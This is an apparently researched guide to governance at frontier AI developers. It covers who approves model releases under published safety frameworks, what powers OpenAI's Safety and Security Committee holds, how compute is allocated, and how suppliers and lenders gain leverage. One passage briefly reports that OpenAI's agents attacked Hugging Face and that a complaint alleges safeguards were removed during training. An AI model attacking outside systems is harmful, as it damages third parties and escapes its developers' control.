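Corporate documents are most reliable on elections, removals and changes to the structure itself. They give much less detail on how directors and managers divide the work below that level, and companies often put important terms in private contracts, such as Anthropic's trust agreement and its agreement with earlier investors. In the view of loops, the investor agreement probably gave those investors' director extra powers. An older version of Anthropic's charter required approval from either that director or 61% of the board for certain matters, which were listed in a secret agreement. Aprill makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, saying that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to publish much.

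None of the five frontier AI decisions normally goes to a shareholder vote. Founder LLC's 50.1% lets four people decide an election or a stockholder resolution, but it doesn't by itself let them launch a model. They may well have that power separately, as executives. Popular AI describes the chain as running from the trust and the founders to the board, which supervises management, and then to the executives and staff who decide how to build, train and deploy Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The prospectus gives far more detail about the top of that chain than about the bottom.

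Frazier looked for the connection between them. He wanted to know who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and in particular whether management must defer to the board. He told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate requiring this.

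## Reading the rules for training and release

The rule that Frazier wanted is more likely to be in a company's safety framework than in its prospectus. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found some provision for accountability in all of them. Most of a framework is about dangerous capabilities and how to test for them. Only a few sentences give anyone a power, and they are easy to misread.

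### Coding a clause

An outsider can copy out those sentences and record five things about each.

- **The role.** This is the person or body that receives the power or duty. Many clauses have only "we", and the right entry is then "nobody specified". Meta, for instance, promised that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".
- **The verb.** Someone who decides or may overrule has a right to settle the matter. Someone who recommends does not, and someone whom others merely consult or inform has less still. "Oversee" could mean any of these. The word "may" also needs care: xAI's policy sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to nothing.
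- **The trigger.** This is the condition that brings the clause into force, such as a test result or a planned release.
- **The step.** Each clause belongs to initiation, ratification, implementation or monitoring. Advice to the person who approves a release goes under ratification, and the verb shows that the adviser doesn't control it.
- **Documented use.** This is any dated occasion on which someone used the power. "None found" is a safer entry than "never", because companies keep many of these decisions confidential.

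Under Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" when tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. This sentence gives the role (the development team), the verb ("apply"), the trigger (crossing the threshold) and the step (implementation), but not who judges whether the safeguards are appropriate. An outsider has to look for that in another clause. If there isn't one, the people who built the model may be judging their own work.

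### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is unusually explicit about decisions. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI defines a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development.

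The first body in the process is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders. Staff send it a report on what the model can do and, if necessary, a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

The group usually makes recommendations, but it also makes some decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the tests depend. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. This power is bigger than it looks, because if the group decides that a model falls outside the framework, nobody has to write the reports or consider the safeguards. Bachrach and Baratz warned about this kind of agenda-setting power.

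One person can also make the decisions that the rules assign to a group. The chair of OpenAI's advisory group makes any final decision the group needs to make. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so the advisers depend on the person they advise for their positions.

In Appendix B, OpenAI defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, though the term suggests a management team. That one person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release the model, so the advisory group can't veto a release. Leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so the group can't formally delay a release either.

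The group could still have a lot of authority. If the chief executive has never launched a model against its advice and would find it hard to do so, its objection may lower the chance of release almost as much as a veto would. The best test would be a release that the group opposed. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation on a model, so evidence of a disagreement should exist inside the company, and former employees may have seen it.

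The last part of the appendix concerns directors. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but the board holds the right to reverse a decision "where necessary". OpenAI wrote this six months before the restructuring that gave the company and the Foundation separate boards, so the framework alone can't show who holds that right today.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

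The more recent text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, in which the attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The memorandum keeps the committee inside the Foundation and gives it two powers that are easy to confuse.

Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

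Clause 9 may go further, because it commits the company and the Foundation to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that no covered release can proceed without the committee's consent. But the clause also describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, and the practice set out in the April framework was to review decisions and sometimes reverse them. The contract should settle the question. OpenAI had to give it to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it. Until someone does, the entry for clause 11 should be "may halt" and the one for clause 9 "approves, extent unclear".

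This helps reconcile seemingly conflicting descriptions of the committee. Delaware's attorney general, whose agreement with OpenAI uses similar wording, calls it a "critical decision maker" in a statement on Delaware News (2025). O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reports that it has the authority to halt releases. Yet Stokel-Walker writes that Sam Altman or someone he designates ultimately decides whether a model is safe enough to release. All three can be right, because Altman or his delegate decides to release the model and the committee can stop that release.

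When a news report says the committee has "final authority", that is accurate only in the sense that the committee can refuse a release. Nothing in the memorandum lets it launch a model that the chief executive wants to hold back. Dahl measured a senator's support and opposition separately for much the same reason.

The committee's power to stop a training run is less clear than its power to stop a release. It oversees safety in "model development and deployment", which includes training, and stopping a run could count as one of the safeguards it may require. But the memorandum expressly allows it to halt only releases. Someone investigating a paused training run should therefore record the committee's formal power to stop the run as likely rather than certain.

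The memorandum also names an individual, which is unusual. Apart from the attorney general and its signatories, it names only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its board gets.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. He said the committee can "request delays" until the company takes certain precautions, which is weaker than the memorandum's "require". The memorandum is better evidence of what the committee may do than one word from an interview. His wording could still reflect how the committee prefers to work, and an interviewer should ask about it.

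There is little evidence of how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI disclosed that the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment for o1, a model it released in 2024, which shows the committee using its power to review a release but not its power to halt one. When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. By the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the arrangement has a named chair and a date, but no published count of challenged decisions and no halt that outsiders can verify. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy non-profit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or could "just be the words on paper".

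The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. But the rule applies to directors and committee members, and an executive usually makes the first decision on a release. If that decision never reaches the board or the committee, the rule has little effect.

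### The other developers

METR found that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all set conditions for halting a release, and that all but xAI's also set conditions for halting development. The policies differ more in how clearly they identify the person who decides.

The table covers the versions that METR compared in December 2025 and OpenAI's memorandum. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its rows apply only to earlier decisions. A researcher should check for newer versions of the others. The case studies cover documented use of the rules, since it can change with every release.

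| Document | Role | What they may do | Trigger | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Decide whether the framework applies | Coverage is unclear | Before ratification |
| | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend | Covered release | Ratification (advice) |
| | Chief executive or delegate | Decide | Covered release | Ratification |
| | Board | Reverse the decision | "Where necessary" | Ratification |
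| OpenAI, memorandum with California (October 2025) | Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt | No threshold needed | Ratification and monitoring |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 (May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Model may have reached a capability threshold | Ratification |
| | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision | Before going ahead under new safeguards | Monitoring |
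| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 (September 2025) | A corporate governance body | Judge whether the safety case is adequate | Model reaches a critical capability level | Ratification |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "Leadership" | Approve, or ask for more work | Planned release | Ratification |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Decide | High or critical risk | Ratification |
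| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Risk owners | Manage assigned risks | Not specified | Implementation |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to answering Frazier's question. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether the safeguards were good enough to proceed. They had to share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but neither had a formal veto, even though the trustees had power over board seats.

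The board had a stronger role in changing the policy, since it had to approve amendments after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes to the framework and the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with a release.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's name is also public. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan in 2024. He is one of the seven members of Founder LLC, so the second signature on a release belonged to a fellow co-founder of Dario Amodei. The two could still have disagreed about a particular model, but an outsider who read only the framework would see two officers checking each other and miss how much else they have in common.

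Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, once the model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before release, but the framework doesn't specify which body decides in a given case. Meta's framework is even vaguer, referring to "leadership". Microsoft identifies a class of officers but lets them delegate. xAI's risk owners are responsible for particular risks, but that is not the same as having the right to stop a launch.

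### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The duty to comply lets the state enforce a company's promises about its own conduct. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation isn't a finding, but the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, usefully described how little the law prescribes. He said a company adopts a plan of its choice and may change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

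On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It makes a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, rather than a person responsible for complying with SB 53. For details of who decides on a deployment, it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. The policy written to satisfy the law therefore reveals less about individual decisions than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote voluntarily.

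It does contain some useful job titles. The head of preparedness, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's legal team decides which updates are required, and the Safety and Security Committee receives the material ones "for oversight". The section is headed "Update and approval process" but doesn't specify anyone whose approval is needed.

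The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about assigning responsibility. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who oversees serious risks, who manages them and who checks that the process works. They report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's summary assigns oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. An outsider can find the directors' names in the Irish company register, but would need separate evidence to establish whether they have any real authority over a model that colleagues train in California.

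The researcher should check whether the final texts of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make a company designate a responsible person. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's approach. An outsider relying on a summary of the earlier bill could therefore expect a role that the final law doesn't require.

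The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Six companies signed it in September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A committee is a role, though its members' names are usually public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cited the accord when it announced assessments by four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, this is monitoring. The assessors receive access to models, code and staff, but ITPro doesn't mention any right to stop the run.

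| Instrument | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | A process, sometimes with job titles |
| EU code of practice | Responsible bodies, if the public summary includes them |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Depends on the final text; check for a duty to designate someone |
| White House accord | That a board committee and an outside auditor should exist; names only if the company gives them |

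### Where the rules run out

Most of these decision rights depend on a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards under the Preparedness Framework only when a model reaches High, and the framework doesn't specify who approves a release below that level. The thresholds also depend on how each document defines harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage from a single incident. A model could therefore pose a risk covered by the Frontier Governance Framework without triggering the Preparedness Framework's decision process. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release doesn't depend on a threshold, and Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns extend to chatbots' effects on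 people's mental health.

OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft's executive officers can designate someone else to make the final decision, and neither framework requires the company to publish the delegate's name. OpenAI's appendix also doesn't prevent the chief executive from choosing the executive who proposed the release, so the same person could both propose and approve it. When a company announces that "leadership" approved a model, outsiders should ask who signed the approval and when that person received the authority to do so.

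The frameworks cover only some internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework can apply to an AI agent that OpenAI uses only in-house, if the agent is a substantial advance on earlier systems. Before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), but it lists only security controls for the High level of AI self-improvement. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use "in some cases". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework extends safety cases to some large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

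The distinction between training and release became a legal issue after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. No court has tested that claim yet. OpenAI has since described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider can conclude that a review takes place, but not that the advisers see every case.

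Companies can also rewrite the rules. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and gave safety drills a lower priority. It also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor, but it would need no one's approval beyond the usual process.

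The Critical level shows why the timing of a rewrite matters. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It doesn't assign this decision to any role, so the decision presumably falls to the chief executive. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, the rewrite was still in progress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A researcher studying those weeks should save the old text and look for any temporary rules that OpenAI's staff were following.

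The agreement with California is harder to change, because OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. But the committee's powers are less secure. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. For a material change to the committee's authority, the memorandum requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period, and gives the attorney general no right to refuse.

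## Finding who decides over compute

Release rules apply to models that a company is already training or planning to launch. By then, someone has bought the chips and assigned some to the team training the model. Safety frameworks rarely identify that person, because a chip order doesn't trigger their rules. Companies mostly handle compute through budgets and supply contracts, so to identify them an outsider has to look in financial filings, reorganisation announcements and the accounts of employees who asked for chips.

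The word "compute" covers three decisions, which often belong to different people.

- **How much to buy** depends on a forecast of demand and on money, so it usually involves the chief executive and the finance chief. Lenders can limit it from outside.
- **Whom to buy from** depends on which chips the engineers can use and which suppliers have any to sell.
- **How to divide it** between research, training, products and safety work sets the heads of those teams against each other, and someone above them has to settle it.

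Mark Zuckerberg publicly assigned some of this work at Meta in January 2026, when he announced a group called Meta Compute. Santosh Janardhan would run the data centres, Daniel Gross would plan long-term capacity and manage supplier partnerships, and Dina Powell McCormick would work with governments on financing. The announcement helps identify who makes the first two decisions, but explaining why a Meta research team got fewer chips than it asked for would require other evidence.

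### How much to buy

Dario Amodei has given his own account of this decision at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

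This rule gives some power to whoever makes the forecast. If an analyst raises the 10th-percentile estimate, the company can order more chips without anyone changing the rule. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the analyst helps initiate the order, even if Amodei ratifies it. In his account, he doesn't say who makes the forecast or who signs the contracts.

The amounts have grown quickly. A draft prospectus in September 2026 put planned spending at 518 billion dollars or more over a decade. The version of 10 November put purchase commitments and leases at 900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, though this includes payments due as late as 2045. EconoTimes reports that 70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and 451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 16.96 billion dollars, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens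 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that pace, a year's revenue would be about 68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the year to September 2027.

The people who signed these contracts have therefore limited what Anthropic's managers can do in 2030, whoever they are by then. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that US$213.8 billion, just under a quarter of a slightly earlier total, is conditional or can be terminated.

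Anthropic also makes smaller purchases at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's third-quarter operating loss to such purchases. The previous quarter had ended with an operating profit of $974 million. Someone decided that serving more customers or running more research was worth the loss, and a researcher who studied only the ten-year contracts would miss that decision.

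OpenAI's experience shows how lenders can affect both how much compute a company gets and who supplies it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, drawing on reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres. Lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, so OpenAI became Oracle's customer instead. At a site in Milam County, Texas, it later reached a compromise: SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, builds and operates the data centre, while OpenAI controls the design, including how the chips connect to one another. OpenAI's executives kept the technical decisions but gave up ownership, largely because of lenders who had no seat on its board.

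### Who gets the chips

OpenAI has the best documented chain from request to approval, thanks to a dispute over its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to that share. From their accounts, the process worked roughly like this:

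1. OpenAI set a compute budget for the team and reassessed it every quarter.
2. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute.
3. Senior executives decided on the requests. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was one of several people involved.
4. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team the answer, which was routinely no.

The sources describe McGrew as the person who delivered the refusals, and they say that Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew may also have had a say. A team member who heard a refusal from him might have concluded that he controlled the chips, so an outsider who wants to know who approved a request needs to ask who was in the discussion before he replied.

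The promise was also hard to monitor because, according to one source, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Without a formula, nobody could show in the first year that the company had broken its promise, so whoever controlled the quarterly budget could put safety work off indefinitely.

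The sources also thought that Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, was the only member with enough influence to get it more chips. Five said the shortage got worse after he lost his standing at the company in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, Sutskever's support helped less than his colleagues believed. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage but doesn't show who caused it.

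This was the chain in 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI has since changed the people in it. In a podcast interview in October 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, then in charge of applications, decided how to split compute between research and products overall. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. By September 2026, Brockman oversaw both products and compute infrastructure, according to *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*, from the Czech technology site CzechCrunch. If he also has a say in the split, the executive responsible for products now helps decide how much compute research gets. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* reports that Uday Ruddarraju replaced Sachin Katti as head of the compute and data-centre units in October 2026, so an organisation chart from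 that summer would already be out of date.

After OpenAI shut down its video generation product, Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company's top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it didn't have enough compute even for those two. This is good evidence of why the product lost its compute, but weak evidence of who made the choice, because he said "we" throughout.

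Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, appears to have a direct role in allocating compute. On an earnings call in January 2026, she told investors that growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would have exceeded 40% if she had given it all the AI chips that had come online in the previous two quarters. She said Microsoft first meets demand for its own Copilot products, then supplies its research teams, and gives Azure what remains. Her wording suggests that she had authority over the allocation, though a finance chief might also speak that way about a decision several executives made together. Investors were asking about Azure, so she had reason to present its slower growth as a choice.

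Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and sells capacity on them to other developers. Every TPU it commits to Anthropic is one that Google DeepMind can't use, so a sales contract with a competitor is also a decision about Google's own research. In December 2025, Google made Amin Vahdat its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The appointment identifies someone responsible for supply, but not who settles conflicts between the cloud business and DeepMind. To find that out, a researcher should ask people who have lost such a conflict.

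Anthropic's prospectus shows roughly how the company divides compute but not who decides. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of the 8.95 billion dollars the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Serving customers took at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource" and doesn't disclose how it chooses the split. The estimate also combines safety research with all other research, so these numbers could stay the same even if a safety team lost half its chips. Tom Brown, one of the seven members of Founder LLC, is chief compute officer, so he is the obvious person to ask about, but his title alone doesn't show which of the three decisions he controls.

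### Leverage without votes

Suppliers can influence these choices even when they have no votes. Anthropic's strategic partners hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. NDTV Profit reports that these shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon or Google can sell shares that give the buyer votes the seller lacked. The Tech Portal reports that each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price.

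The same companies sell Anthropic much of its compute. The table lists the contracts in the October prospectus, as Tom's Hardware summarises them. The amounts are a mix of minimums, maximums and estimates, so they don't add up to a precise total.

| Supplier | Amount (billion dollars) | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google TPUs) | About 161.2 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least 114.5, to 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
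| TPU providers, including Google | 125 to 150, for delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least 110, to 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9, to 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6, into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
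| Lambda | About 41.3, into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed 20 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |

Minimum payments are one source of leverage for suppliers. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, quotes what Anthropic told investors about its Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Because Anthropic owes Google the minimum either way, moving that work to another supplier means paying twice. Prepayment has a similar effect because a customer that leaves early may lose what it has already paid.

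An exclusivity clause goes further and forbids the developer from buying compute elsewhere. A consultation right is weaker, since it only requires the developer to discuss certain decisions with its partner in advance. The partner gets early information and a chance to object, but not a veto.

The right to leave can also favour the supplier. Either side can end the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under it, or $9.3 billion a quarter. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports a total compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. SpaceXAI, a competitor, will therefore be able to withdraw more capacity, measured by cost, than Anthropic was using in that quarter, though carrying out such a threat would cost SpaceXAI the income. The contracts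 that are hardest for Anthropic to leave may be safer in this respect, because some of them, such as the Broadcom leases, bind both sides.

A supplier can also decline to sell. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs.

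Some suppliers also lend money. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a deal in which Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender may exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. Executives deciding whether to delay a profitable model would have to consider that penalty, even though Broadcom has no part in the release decision.

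The contracts support the claim that slowing down would be expensive, but not Rosenbacke and colleagues' stronger conclusion that investors who have bet on speed will not let the companies slow down. The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips, but the reported terms don't oblige it to train a more capable model on them. If it paused a training run, it could use the chips for safety research or to serve customers, whose demand it can't fully meet.

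Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its suppliers. According to UA.News, the company has software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it plans to lease capacity in data centres that its competitors don't own. Suppliers depend on Anthropic as well. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the financing for its equipment and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying.

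### How competition law tests for control

Competition authorities have had to decide whether this kind of leverage amounts to control, and they can demand contracts that outsiders never see. Under the United Kingdom's Enterprise Act 2002, one company can have three levels of control over another. The lowest is material influence, where a company can significantly affect the other's policy but not dictate it. The next is de facto control, where a company determines the other's policy in practice without holding a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, normally more than half the votes.

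Material influence can come from shares, board seats or commercial arrangements such as dependence on a supplier. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which applies the law, generally presumes material influence when a company has more than 25% of the votes, but can find it with far less. Moving to a higher level of control can count as a new merger.

The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 depended on that last rule. The CMA believed Microsoft had acquired material influence when it first invested in 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control. It had opened its inquiry partly because of Microsoft's role in Altman's return in November 2023. It concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. An important reason was that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft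 for compute. The CMA found only that there was no new merger to investigate, and it cautioned against reading the decision as a verdict on competition, though some headlines reported that it had cleared the partnership.

Of the CMA's two decisions on Anthropic in 2024, only the one about Google made a finding on influence. In September, the CMA closed the Amazon case for lack of jurisdiction, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. It did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had, so the decision does not prove Anthropic's independence. In November, it considered Google's non-voting shares together with its commercial agreements and found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. That finding applies only to the facts of that year.

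An outsider can apply the same test to Anthropic today. Google still has no general vote, so the remaining question is how much Anthropic depends on it commercially. Google's own contract makes up less than 15% of the deals in the table, but slightly over half of the total value is for TPUs, which Google designs, including those that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Anthropic may therefore depend on Google's technology much more than the Google contract alone suggests, but it also has more suppliers than it did in 2024. An outsider would next need to establish how quickly Anthropic could move a large training run off TPUs, because counting shares or contracts is not enough.

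The turnover finding may also be out of date. The UK threshold has risen to £100 million, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's worldwide revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, catalogues the rights in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, without deciding whether anyone had control. The cloud companies acquired equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue, along with various consultation, control and exclusivity rights and access to technology and confidential business information. The developers got money and discounted compute but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such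 terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers.

Several of these contracts have changed since. Within days of the report, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity and took a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, which left OpenAI free to choose other suppliers, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

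Anthropic's arrangements have also changed. *Novi moćan AI savez*, from the Croatian news site tportal, reports that Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy 30 billion dollars of compute from Microsoft, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to 5 billion dollars in Anthropic and Nvidia up to 10 billion. A researcher should also check whether Amazon and Google kept their consultation rights after the 2026 listing, since private investor agreements often end when a company goes public.

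### Documents to check

Disclosures by the other party to a contract are easy to overlook. Anthropic had published no prospectus when a SpaceX filing showed that Anthropic would pay 1.25 billion dollars a month for capacity at a data centre in Memphis (Your AI Reference, 2026, citing CNBC). The later agreements in the table have enlarged that deal.

| Document | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
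|---|---|---|
| Developer's prospectus and later financial reports | Size of commitments, due dates, exit terms | Who approved each contract; how much compute safety work gets |
| Filings by suppliers and lenders | Contracts the developer hasn't disclosed | The developer's reasons and its other options |
| Supply contracts, where companies file them | Minimum payments, exclusivity, notice periods | Redacted prices and side agreements |
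| Earnings calls | Priorities, in the finance chief's own words | Disagreements among executives |
| Competition authorities' decisions and reports | Rights in private contracts; degree of dependence | Confidential terms and later amendments |
| Reorganisation announcements | Who runs compute, and from what date | Whether that person can refuse a request |
| Internal budgets and request records, if a court case makes them public | Who asked, who refused and when | Conversations before the request |
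| Interviews with current and former staff | Refusals, and who could get them reversed | Requests that nobody bothered to make |

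## Weighing executives' accounts of their own influence

Much of what outsiders know about who allocates the chips comes from a few remarks, such as Amy Hood's about Azure and Greg Brockman's about OpenAI's cancelled video product. Neither was answering a question about who made the decision. Such remarks are worth collecting, but some are much better evidence than others.

### What a false statement would cost

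One way to sort statements is by what the speaker would lose if they proved false.

| Source | What a false statement could cost | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury | Narrow answers, and "I don't recall" |
| Securities filings | Lawsuits by investors against the company, its directors and the executives who signed | Opinions that nobody can disprove |
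| Internal messages disclosed in court | The trust of colleagues who knew the facts | Each side shows the court the extracts that help it |
| Memos and talks to staff | The trust of staff, and a damaging leak | The author wants to persuade, and may expect a leak |
| Interviews | Usually only embarrassment | Vague questions, editing and translation |
| Essays | Usually only embarrassment | The author chooses which questions to answer |

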